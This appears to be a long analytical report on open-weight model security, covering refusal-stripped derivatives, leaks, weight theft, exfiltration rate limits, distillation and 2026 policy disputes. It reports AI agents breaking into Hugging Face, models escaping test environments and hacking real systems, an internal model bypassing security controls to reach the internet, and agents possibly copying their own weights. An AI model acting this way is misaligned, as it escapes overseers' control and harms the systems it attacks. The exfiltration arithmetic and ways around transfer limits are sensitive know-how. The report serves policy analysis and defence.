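A derivative's model card is also, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derivatives' cards contain wording that marks them as automatically generated. Shorter documentation matters little for a compressed copy that links to the original, but more for a fine-tuned model that behaves differently. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer tests one specific version before release, and nobody has to test the derivatives before people use them. A business running a derivative may be relying on the original's safety results when they no longer apply.

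### Versions altered to remove refusals

Some derivatives exist mainly to answer requests that the original model refuses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) and 10a Labs each tried to count these altered versions on Hugging Face.

| Source | Data up to | Altered models found | How the researchers identified them |
|---|---|---|---|
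| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,598 | Machine learning, applied to more than 700,000 language models |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions, followed by filters |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | Keywords, followed by sorting with GPT-5 |

The counts come from different methods, so they do not form a trend. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which could catch models with their refusals intact. 10a Labs discarded 30 percent of its search results as false matches but did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand. Its total consists of 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merged models, so the first number is the relevant one for counting distinct altered models.

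Download totals differ even more. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in all, while Sokhansanj found 43.1 million. A few popular models account for much of these totals. Only about 8 percent of the models that Lin and colleagues found had more than 10,000 downloads, but the tenth most popular had 2.6 million. Including or excluding a handful could therefore change the total by tens of millions.

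Growth is easier to judge from figures that come from a single source. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 new altered originals a month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after a free program had automated most of the work. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU, says that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

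Altered versions of open-weight models now appear soon after release. The maker of a program that removes safeguards claimed to have stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B on a Friday in August 2026. According to Engenious, a company blog, the first altered version appeared on Saturday and a compressed one for personal computers on Sunday. By Monday, the Saturday version had been downloaded 4,285 times.

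Demand for a later Qwen model was much greater. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B on 2 December 2026, and within a week altered versions of it had been downloaded more than 10 million times, according to Tech Times UK's *Millions Flock to Uncensored AI as Developers Tear Down Chatbot Safety Guardrails* (2026). That is nearly a quarter of the downloads Sokhansanj counted for all altered models up to September 2025. The Tech Times figure includes repeated and automated downloads, so the number of people who downloaded these versions is unknown and could be far smaller.

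A model that no longer refuses may still give a poor answer. The makers of one altered Qwen4-35B said refusals fell from 99 to 1 in 100 harmful prompts, but the model answered only 66 of the 100 in full. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and found that they complied at least partly with 80 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 percent for unaltered ones. Alteration can also damage a model's general performance, particularly in the largest models, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the terrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*.

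Most altered models are not near the frontier. 10a Labs found that 41 percent have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. But OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that people would alter it, and they have done so hundreds of times since its release, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Hugging Face also hosted altered versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

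### When a developer deletes a model

Microsoft has deleted at least three published models, and other people kept each one available. In April 2024 its researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2, then took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

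The second model, VibeVoice, generates realistic speech. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It also removed the largest version's weights from Hugging Face, but someone had uploaded a copy on 4 September, and the mirror *vibevoice-models* still offers it.

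The third was an image generator, Mage-Flow, which Microsoft (2026) released on 22 July 2026 and later removed from Hugging Face. A user who had kept a copy uploaded it unchanged to a page also called *Mage-Flow*. The model's MIT licence permitted this. A group called Comfy-Org had repackaged the files for a different program.

Deletion has more effect on people who rely on the official source. *Model Consoles*, a support exchange, records that a software store for personal servers had to withdraw one compressed version of a model called Ornith after the model's developer deleted the file. Customers asked the store to let them decide when to accept such changes. Deleting a dangerous model may therefore cut off mostly people who were using it as intended, while anyone determined to misuse it can switch to a mirror.

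Hugging Face can also remove models that other people have altered. In October 2026 it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found other altered models by the same maker still on the site, along with models from other accounts that made similar claims. Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to break into systems but do not make clear whether a model with its refusals removed counts as one. The company did not explain why it had removed one model and not the others.

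10a Labs argues that removing an altered original barely reduces supply, because other accounts have republished each one 2.4 times on average. But one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 compressed copies, more than nine each, while other producers' models averaged fewer than two. Some originals may have no copies, so deleting them would leave no version on the site.

Republishing is also concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of the three, with 936 models, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says copies of that account's models survive elsewhere but doesn't report how many. That count would be the best available test of whether removals work.

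### Why fixes reach only some copies

When a developer publishes corrected weights, mirrors and derivatives don't change until other people update them. The owner of a mirror has to replace the files. Someone who made a compressed version has to compress the new weights, and someone who fine-tuned the model has to repeat the fine-tuning, which requires the data they used the first time. The maker of a merged model may need corrections from two developers before merging it again.

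Losses add up over several generations. If a share p of maintainers pass on a correction at each step, and every derivative depends on its parent, the correction reaches

pᵏ

of the models k steps from the original. If half of the maintainers act, half of the direct derivatives get the correction but only one in 16 of the models four steps away. Real families differ, since some maintainers go back to the original, but a tree as deep as IBM's gives a correction several chances to stall.

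Some users chose a model because it doesn't refuse requests, and they don't want an update that strengthens its refusals.

The programs that run the weights also need careful configuration, because a server meant to accept requests only from its own machine or office network may accept them from anyone on the internet. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Nearly half could use tools as well as produce text. The companies gathered the data over almost ten months, so fewer servers would have been reachable on any one day. A stranger who finds such a server can use the model at the owner's expense and, if the server has tools, may be able to make the model act on other systems.

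### Documented misuse

The best-documented misuse involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. In a statement about VibeVoice, Microsoft also confirmed misuse but did not describe any cases.

For language models, much of the public evidence is people's own statements about what they have done or want to do. WYSU reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an altered model to research explosives for an attack in the United States, but the claim rests on that person's word. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI help with scam calls was told about a program that removes models' refusals, but the exchange doesn't show that the user completed a fraud.

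10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. It classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. This is good evidence that people are building tools for crime, but it doesn't show how many of the tools work or whether anyone has used them against a victim. Laboratory tests don't show actual criminal use either. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 can attack known browser flaws, which means criminals could use the model this way, but the finding doesn't show that they have.

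Misuse is harder to confirm for open-weight models than for closed ones, because no provider monitors private machines. An investigator may learn of misuse only after seizing a computer or persuading a suspect to talk. A short list of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### Defensive and research use

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's systems. The security team first asked a closed frontier model to analyse the attack logs, but its safeguards blocked the request because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then used an open-weight model on its own infrastructure, which also kept the sensitive data in-house, according to the security company ThreatDown.

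Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, calls this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. The case is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a model without a provider's restrictions at short notice. It doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, who can download them too. Vetted access to a closed model might also have solved the problem if the team had arranged it before the attack.

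Altered models have legitimate users too. WYSU quotes a security executive who says the models help with cybersecurity research, and a terrorism researcher who says police may use them to simulate attacks. One seller of access to altered models analysed about 150,000 requests from 157 paying customers, according to Tech Times UK. Coding tools and other agents sent 54 percent of the requests, while chat, roleplay and creative applications sent about 1 percent. The seller suggested that closed models had been interrupting routine technical work. But it did not keep the prompts, so it could not tell whether the agents were repairing software or attacking it.

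Andrew Arditi co-wrote a 2024 paper on what makes AI models refuse requests. The paper helped safety researchers understand this basic safeguard, but it also gave others a cheap way to remove it. When asked whether Hugging Face should host the altered models, Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

### Tracing a model to its source

An investigator who finds an unnamed model on a server, or a developer who suspects that a competitor has broken a licence, needs to know where the weights came from. A hash can identify an exact copy, but it changes if someone compresses or fine-tunes the model. The parent model listed on a Hugging Face page is more useful for derivatives, if the uploader filled it in honestly. 10a Labs could not establish the origin of 6.3 percent of the repositories it collected, mostly compressed copies of models with invented names. Those uploaders were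 probably just careless, but someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could do so as easily.

A watermark is a deliberate mark that helps identify a model or its output. Casper and colleagues describe several kinds, some easier for users to remove than others.

| Kind of mark | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mark added during writing | Software steers the choice of words into a detectable pattern | A user can run the weights with other software |
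| Trained behaviour | The model responds in an unusual way that the developer can recognise | Further training may weaken the response |
| Pattern in the weights | The developer adds faint noise to many of the numbers | Compression, merging or further training may blur it |

A stronger mark is more likely to survive these changes, but it is easier to notice and may affect the model's performance. Researchers have not found a reliable compromise.

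A copy of a model can preserve safeguards built into its weights. According to its description, the VibeVoice mirror has three such safeguards: an audible statement that AI produced the speech, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests for detecting abuse. The log cannot be built into the weights, because weights are only numbers and other software has to record the requests. If the watermark survives, it can show that a recording came from VibeVoice but not who made it.

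Other methods can trace a model's origin without a deliberate mark. Fine-tuning usually leaves many of the parent's weights nearly the same, whereas two models trained separately have unrelated weights. Researchers can use statistical tests of this similarity to judge whether two models share an origin, and they have reconstructed family trees from weights alone. The similarity is harder to remove than a name on a web page, but an investigator needs both sets of weights to measure it, and may not have them if the suspect model is available only through an API. The comparison also wouldn't detect distillation, which doesn't copy weights.

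## How unpublished weights leak

Keeping weights private limits misuse only until they leak. Anyone who obtained the weights of Claude Fable 5 could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers and try to train away its refusals.

News reports often confuse leaks, thefts and distillation. In a leak, someone who received the weights from the developer passes them on. In a theft, someone takes the weights from the developer or its cloud provider without permission. In distillation, a competitor copies some of the model's abilities by training on its answers, and the weights stay on the developer's servers.

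### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and company laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta gave approved applicants access for non-commercial research only. On 3 March an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the weights.

The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to others. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but no single company hosted the torrent. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models totaled about 235 GB and the smallest was about 13 GB, so someone with a home connection could download them overnight.

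Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended how it had released the model. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran a compressed LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had weighed the risks. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, in July and allowed most commercial uses.

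Meta vetted the researchers who received the weights but did not restrict what they could do with the files. Any of them could copy the weights as easily as any other large file, so a single careless recipient could leak them.

### Miqu, 2024

On 28 January 2024 a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, a closed model from the French company Mistral AI. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer.

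Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked version was compressed and carried a watermark. Mensch did not demand its removal, but suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider giving credit. Other users converted the files back to a 16-bit format, which made the model easier to fine-tune but could not restore the precision lost in compression. They then published derivatives.

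Mistral gave its weights to far fewer recipients than Meta did, and they were businesses with contracts and reputations to protect, but an employee at one of them still leaked the weights. A contract lets the vendor sue, and a watermark unique to each customer could identify which one was responsible, but neither can undo a leak.

This matters for the closed models that vendors now install at customers' sites. Google's sealed virtual machines address the weakness that Miqu exposed, because the customer's staff can use Gemini without ever holding a readable copy of its weights. But each installation also puts the weights in another building. If every site has the same independent probability p of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n sites is

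1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 percent and 500 sites, that comes to 39 percent. Nobody knows the real value of p, and the sites are not independent, since a flaw in the chips they all use would expose all of them.

Researchers have already found such flaws. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device between a server's processor and its memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, the team extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove that they are running approved software. The attack requires physical access to the machine. A stranger would struggle to get that access at a cloud company's data centre, but a customer has it in its own server room. AWS operates the equipment for Claude's on-premise service, so the customer's administrators have no access to the system, but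 they can still enter the building where it is kept.

### Theft and the public record

In the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer, Google engineer Linwei Ding took more than 1,000 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data-centre software, but no weights. According to the US Justice Department, Ding pasted the contents into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

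In summer 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. These security incidents differ from weight leaks because the models acted through their tools, which they can do while their weights stay in place.

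The public record doesn't reliably show how often model weights are stolen. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone posted the files. A government or competitor that stole weights for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it.

The most valuable targets may be models that outsiders have never used. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model from customers does not protect its weights from a thief who can reach the servers that hold them.

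### How developers protect weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws. It also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Typical resources behind the attack |
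|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

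The simplest protection is to keep few copies. Every server that holds readable weights is a target, as is every backup and every research machine with an old version. A popular closed model has to run in many data centres, some owned by cloud companies, so its developer also has to decide how far to trust those companies' staff.

Developers can also require two people to approve any access to the weights. An attacker who steals one employee's password then needs a second employee's password, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. The rule is weaker if colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them.

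Nevo and colleagues recommended confidential computing to protect weights while a model runs. Google's sealed virtual machines use this technique to unlock the weights only for approved software. The researchers also recommended programmes to detect insider threats and tests by outside teams who try to break in. They thought protection against the most capable states would also need new security technology and help from national security agencies.

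### What developers commit to

METR compared twelve developers' safety policies in December 2025 and found that all but Naver's included measures to protect weights. Most of the other eleven developers promise stronger protection as a model's dangerous abilities increase. OpenAI requires security controls even during development for models that reach its High threshold, because weights can be stolen before launch. Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for models that cross its first thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

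Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had put its ASL-3 security standard in place for Claude Opus 4. The measures included two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. The standard covers theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not by states that specifically target Anthropic or insiders with deep access to its systems. This is Anthropic's own account, and its partly justified secrecy about the details makes the account hard for others to check.

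The commitments also change often. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its safety policy taking effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Version 3 requires a separate "Frontier Safety Roadmap" for security and other protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why those plans are not in the policy itself, and objects that the company now only has to make a good argument for a release and also decides whether the argument is good enough.

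DeepSeek also has weights to protect whenever it has not published them. Its December policy commits it to defending its models and infrastructure against unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft of parameters, according to 程.

Weight security may also have to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere. An agent that works on a developer's code and servers could try to do this, and it would already be inside the network that an outside attacker has to break into. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by models that Anthropic uses internally.

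### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this and other steps as a voluntary start on the rules he wants legislators to adopt. The delay of at least six weeks is meant partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights" (essay quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

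Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision to delay training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay makes sense as a security measure because developers save copies of the weights throughout a training run. If defences were ready only on launch day, increasingly capable copies would be exposed for months.

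Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. This access need not include the weights, but each new account on internal systems is another that an attacker could steal.

程 reports that OpenAI made a similar announcement about strengthening weight security at the same time. OpenAI's essay of that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, instead argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Lotz, it also proposes shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. OpenAI's more concrete security work dates from the summer. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed securing its research environments among the company's new safeguards, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging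 Face. Lotz reports that in September the company delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission.

### Why size protects weights, and compression undoes it

Ding's documents were small enough to upload unnoticed. The weights of a frontier model are not, and a developer can exploit this by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. If the file has S bytes and the connection carries R bits per second, copying it takes

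t = 8S ÷ R

seconds. The table applies this to a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its last column assumes the 1.125-bit compression that Hugging Face described for a much smaller model.

| Outgoing limit | 16 bits (5.6 TB) | 4 bits (1.4 TB) | 1.125 bits (394 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 75 minutes | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 5.2 days | 31 hours | 9 hours |
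| 10 megabits per second | 52 days | 13 days | 3.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 17 months | 130 days | 36 days |

Without a limit on upload speed, a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone read the first alert. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying the full file would take more than seven weeks, giving the security team that long to notice a steady flow of data to an unfamiliar address.

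Compression shortens the transfer time by the same factor as it shrinks the file. A thief who can accept a somewhat worse model needs less than four days instead of 52. The developer therefore has to set the limit for the smallest version worth stealing. If its staff can reliably detect and stop a transfer within a week, a limit of 74 megabits per second protects the 16-bit file, but protecting the most compressed version requires a limit of 5 megabits per second. Unless the developer already serves customers from a compressed version, the thief would first have to compress the weights inside the protected environment, which takes access and computing power and gives the defenders another chance to notice.

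A very low limit is practical for a single server because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a server that writes 10,000 tokens per second sends out roughly 0.3 megabits per second. Such a low limit is much less practical for a whole company. If a tenth of the 40 trillion tokens that Fireworks processes each day are output, its answers come to about 16 TB a day, nearly three copies of the model in the table. The limit therefore has to apply to each machine or small group of machines, and a thief who controls many of them can send a different piece of the model through each.

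Developers have to move new weights between data centres quickly, so they need fast routes that are exempt from the transfer limit. These routes create another gap and need their own approval and encryption. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The 4-bit version fits on a pocket-sized drive, which is another reason weights on a customer's premises are harder to protect.

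### Distillation

A distiller gets the model's answers through the API, as any customer would, without breaking into the developer's network. It is hard for the developer to tell a distiller from a heavy user.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some requests attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which makes better training material than the answer alone. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. Both companies compete with those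 they accused, and the evidence consists largely of account records that outsiders cannot inspect.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some containing text written by OpenAI's models. The denial was limited to R1 and did not cover Claude. Other critics replied that American developers had trained their models on other people's writing without asking.

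The volume of data alone doesn't show how much distillation helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges held 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But distillation mostly replaces the later stages of training, where much smaller datasets have large effects.

DeepSeek's R1 paper contains one of the clearest measurements of distillation. It compares two ways of training an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. The version trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers solved 47 percent of the questions in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The version trained on about 800,000 examples, produced mostly with R1, solved 72.6 percent, while R1 itself solved 79.8 percent. Distillation thus closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the first version and R1. However, the distilled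 model learned from R1's full reasoning, and closed developers usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found distillation less effective. Models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but improved little on tasks that the examples did not cover. The two results can both be true, because distillation works well in fields where the distiller asks many questions and the student model is already strong, and much less well elsewhere.

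In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. He considers it a way to partly evade limits on chips, because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 93 days on Raschka's index, which is consistent with his claim but also with Moonshot having closed most of the distance through its own research. Testing which explanation is right would require training the same model with and without the closed model's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, and no outsider can do that for Kimi.

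Distillation gives a competitor less than theft would. A thief gets the whole model at once, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about. A thief can also take a model that the developer has never offered to customers, which a distiller couldn't copy without being able to query it.

### Whether a leaked model counts as available

A developer that judges releases by marginal risk, as DeepSeek does, would have to decide whether to include leaked models in its reference set. A leaked model has no licence and its developer never chose to publish it, but anyone can download it, and the marginal-risk argument depends on that availability.

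Suppose again that the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack ability and the best closed model scores 80. If the closed model leaks and DeepSeek counts it as available, the open-weight bar rises to 80 and the middle tier, L2, disappears. A candidate that scores 79 then drops from L2 to L1 and needs only the routine assessment.

There is a reasonable case for counting a leaked model when comparing a new release with models already available. Criminals can use the leaked model, while law-abiding banks and hospitals can't, so publishing a model of similar ability would mainly help defenders catch up. But the leaked model may be hard to find, expensive to run or damaged by compression, whereas publication under a permissive licence would put the same ability on every hosting service. A single theft would also lower the requirements for every developer that uses this comparison,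 including one that had been careless with its own weights.

If a developer counts leaked models, it should test the files that are in circulation. A compressed copy that scored 72 instead of 80 would leave the candidate at 79 in L2. The developer should also exclude a model that a government has stolen and kept to itself, because ordinary attackers still can't get it.

A leak in 2026 would shift Meta's baseline, as a published model does, but not the fixed baselines that OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. OpenAI's option to adjust its requirements after another developer's release would probably not apply, because the developer of a stolen model has not released it.

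## What governments can still control

Governments can still influence which models come next, who may use the existing ones, and how much damage those models do, but they cannot recall published or leaked weights.

| When a government acts | Typical measures | What they can reach once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limits on chips and distillation | Later models only |
| Before release | Mandatory safety tests | Later models; results can still warn buyers and defenders |
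| Publication | Conditions on release, takedown orders | The official download and law-abiding hosts |
| Business use | Bans, disclosure, purchasing rules | Companies that obey the law |
| After harm | Prosecution, sanctions, lawsuits, repairs | Culprits whom investigators can identify, and the systems they attacked |

### The July 2026 dispute

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the model nearly matched the leading American models at a fraction of the price. Press reports soon suggested that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the administration was also weighing sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. The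 government had not yet written detailed safety standards for American models either, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

On 24 July, 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open weights. They argued that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, increase competition, and free customers from depending on one provider. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they thought openness might make AI safer, because more people can look for a model's faults, while a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They also asked the government not to treat all distillation as theft.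 The letter does not mention China, although the proposed bans were about Chinese models.

Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 signatories, including Amazon and DoorDash but not Anthropic.

Dario Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so a rule about open weights would not help. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, where he thought open-weight models could carry more risk than closed ones.

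He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

Critics, including David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had "never been my goal". He also said that testing rules should exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that an exemption based on capability is the right structure, but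 that AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone.

The exemption would not help a well-funded developer that wants to publish weights near the frontier. Its model could fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes because of the provider's safeguards. Mandatory testing could therefore work as a ban on publishing the most capable models. Anthropic would also gain from the other two measures, which slow down cheaper competitors. This does not make its safety argument wrong, and the signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, and signatories such as Together AI and Fireworks host them.

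### Whether wide access favours defenders

The signatories argue that cybersecurity defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The July break-in at Hugging Face, where the security team had to fall back on an open-weight model, supports their argument. Mishcon de Reya adds that OpenAI, whose closed models carried out the attack, took about ten days to identify the problem.

Attackers, however, need only one way in. Suppose a company has 500 systems and a 99 percent chance of repairing each one in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system stays vulnerable is

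1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

A better model can find more software flaws for a company, but the company's staff still have to install the fixes. Software makers have an advantage over attackers because they can search their code before release and fix a flaw for every customer at once. Wide access to such models is therefore more likely to help defenders where fixes reach users quickly, as on a cloud service, and to help attackers where fixes take months, as on hospital equipment.

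A head start such as Project Glasswing helps defenders if they finish the repairs before attackers get a comparable model. In this case they had about five months before GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Mishcon de Reya thinks the case for withholding weights becomes much stronger once models consistently outperform human experts at hacking.

Real attacks are harder to interpret. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites breaches at several South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model with an open-source hacking tool from China. The breaches are evidence against open weights only if the attacker ran downloaded weights or used another company's host, because DeepSeek can ban users of its own service.

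The signatories' argument about defenders is specific to cybersecurity and much weaker for biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, and distribution took longer still. A model that sped up vaccine design would have saved little of that time.

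Biological attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Restricting access to models hurts defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because relatively few people develop vaccines and a provider could vet them, whereas almost every organisation has software to protect.

Amodei wants pre-release tests to settle these questions. Tests can show how much a model helps attackers, but not whether it helps defenders more, because that also depends on how fast companies install patches and factories make vaccines.

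### Chips and training

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are scarce, physical and traceable. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers Chinese companies' use of chips they never import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parent companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits.

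Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but American developers' defences against distillation helped to delay it, and the chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

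A longer interval between releases would leave users of open-weight models further behind. If a developer trails the frontier by L months on release day and publishes every T months, its latest model is on average

L + T ÷ 2

months behind, assuming steady progress at the frontier. With L at three months, roughly Moonshot's recent lag, the average is six months for a six-month interval and nine for a yearly one.

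Chip controls cannot make a published model less capable, and better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion.

Government action on distillation has been slower. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". But according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to named organisations, and Z.ai was already on it.

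### Tests before release

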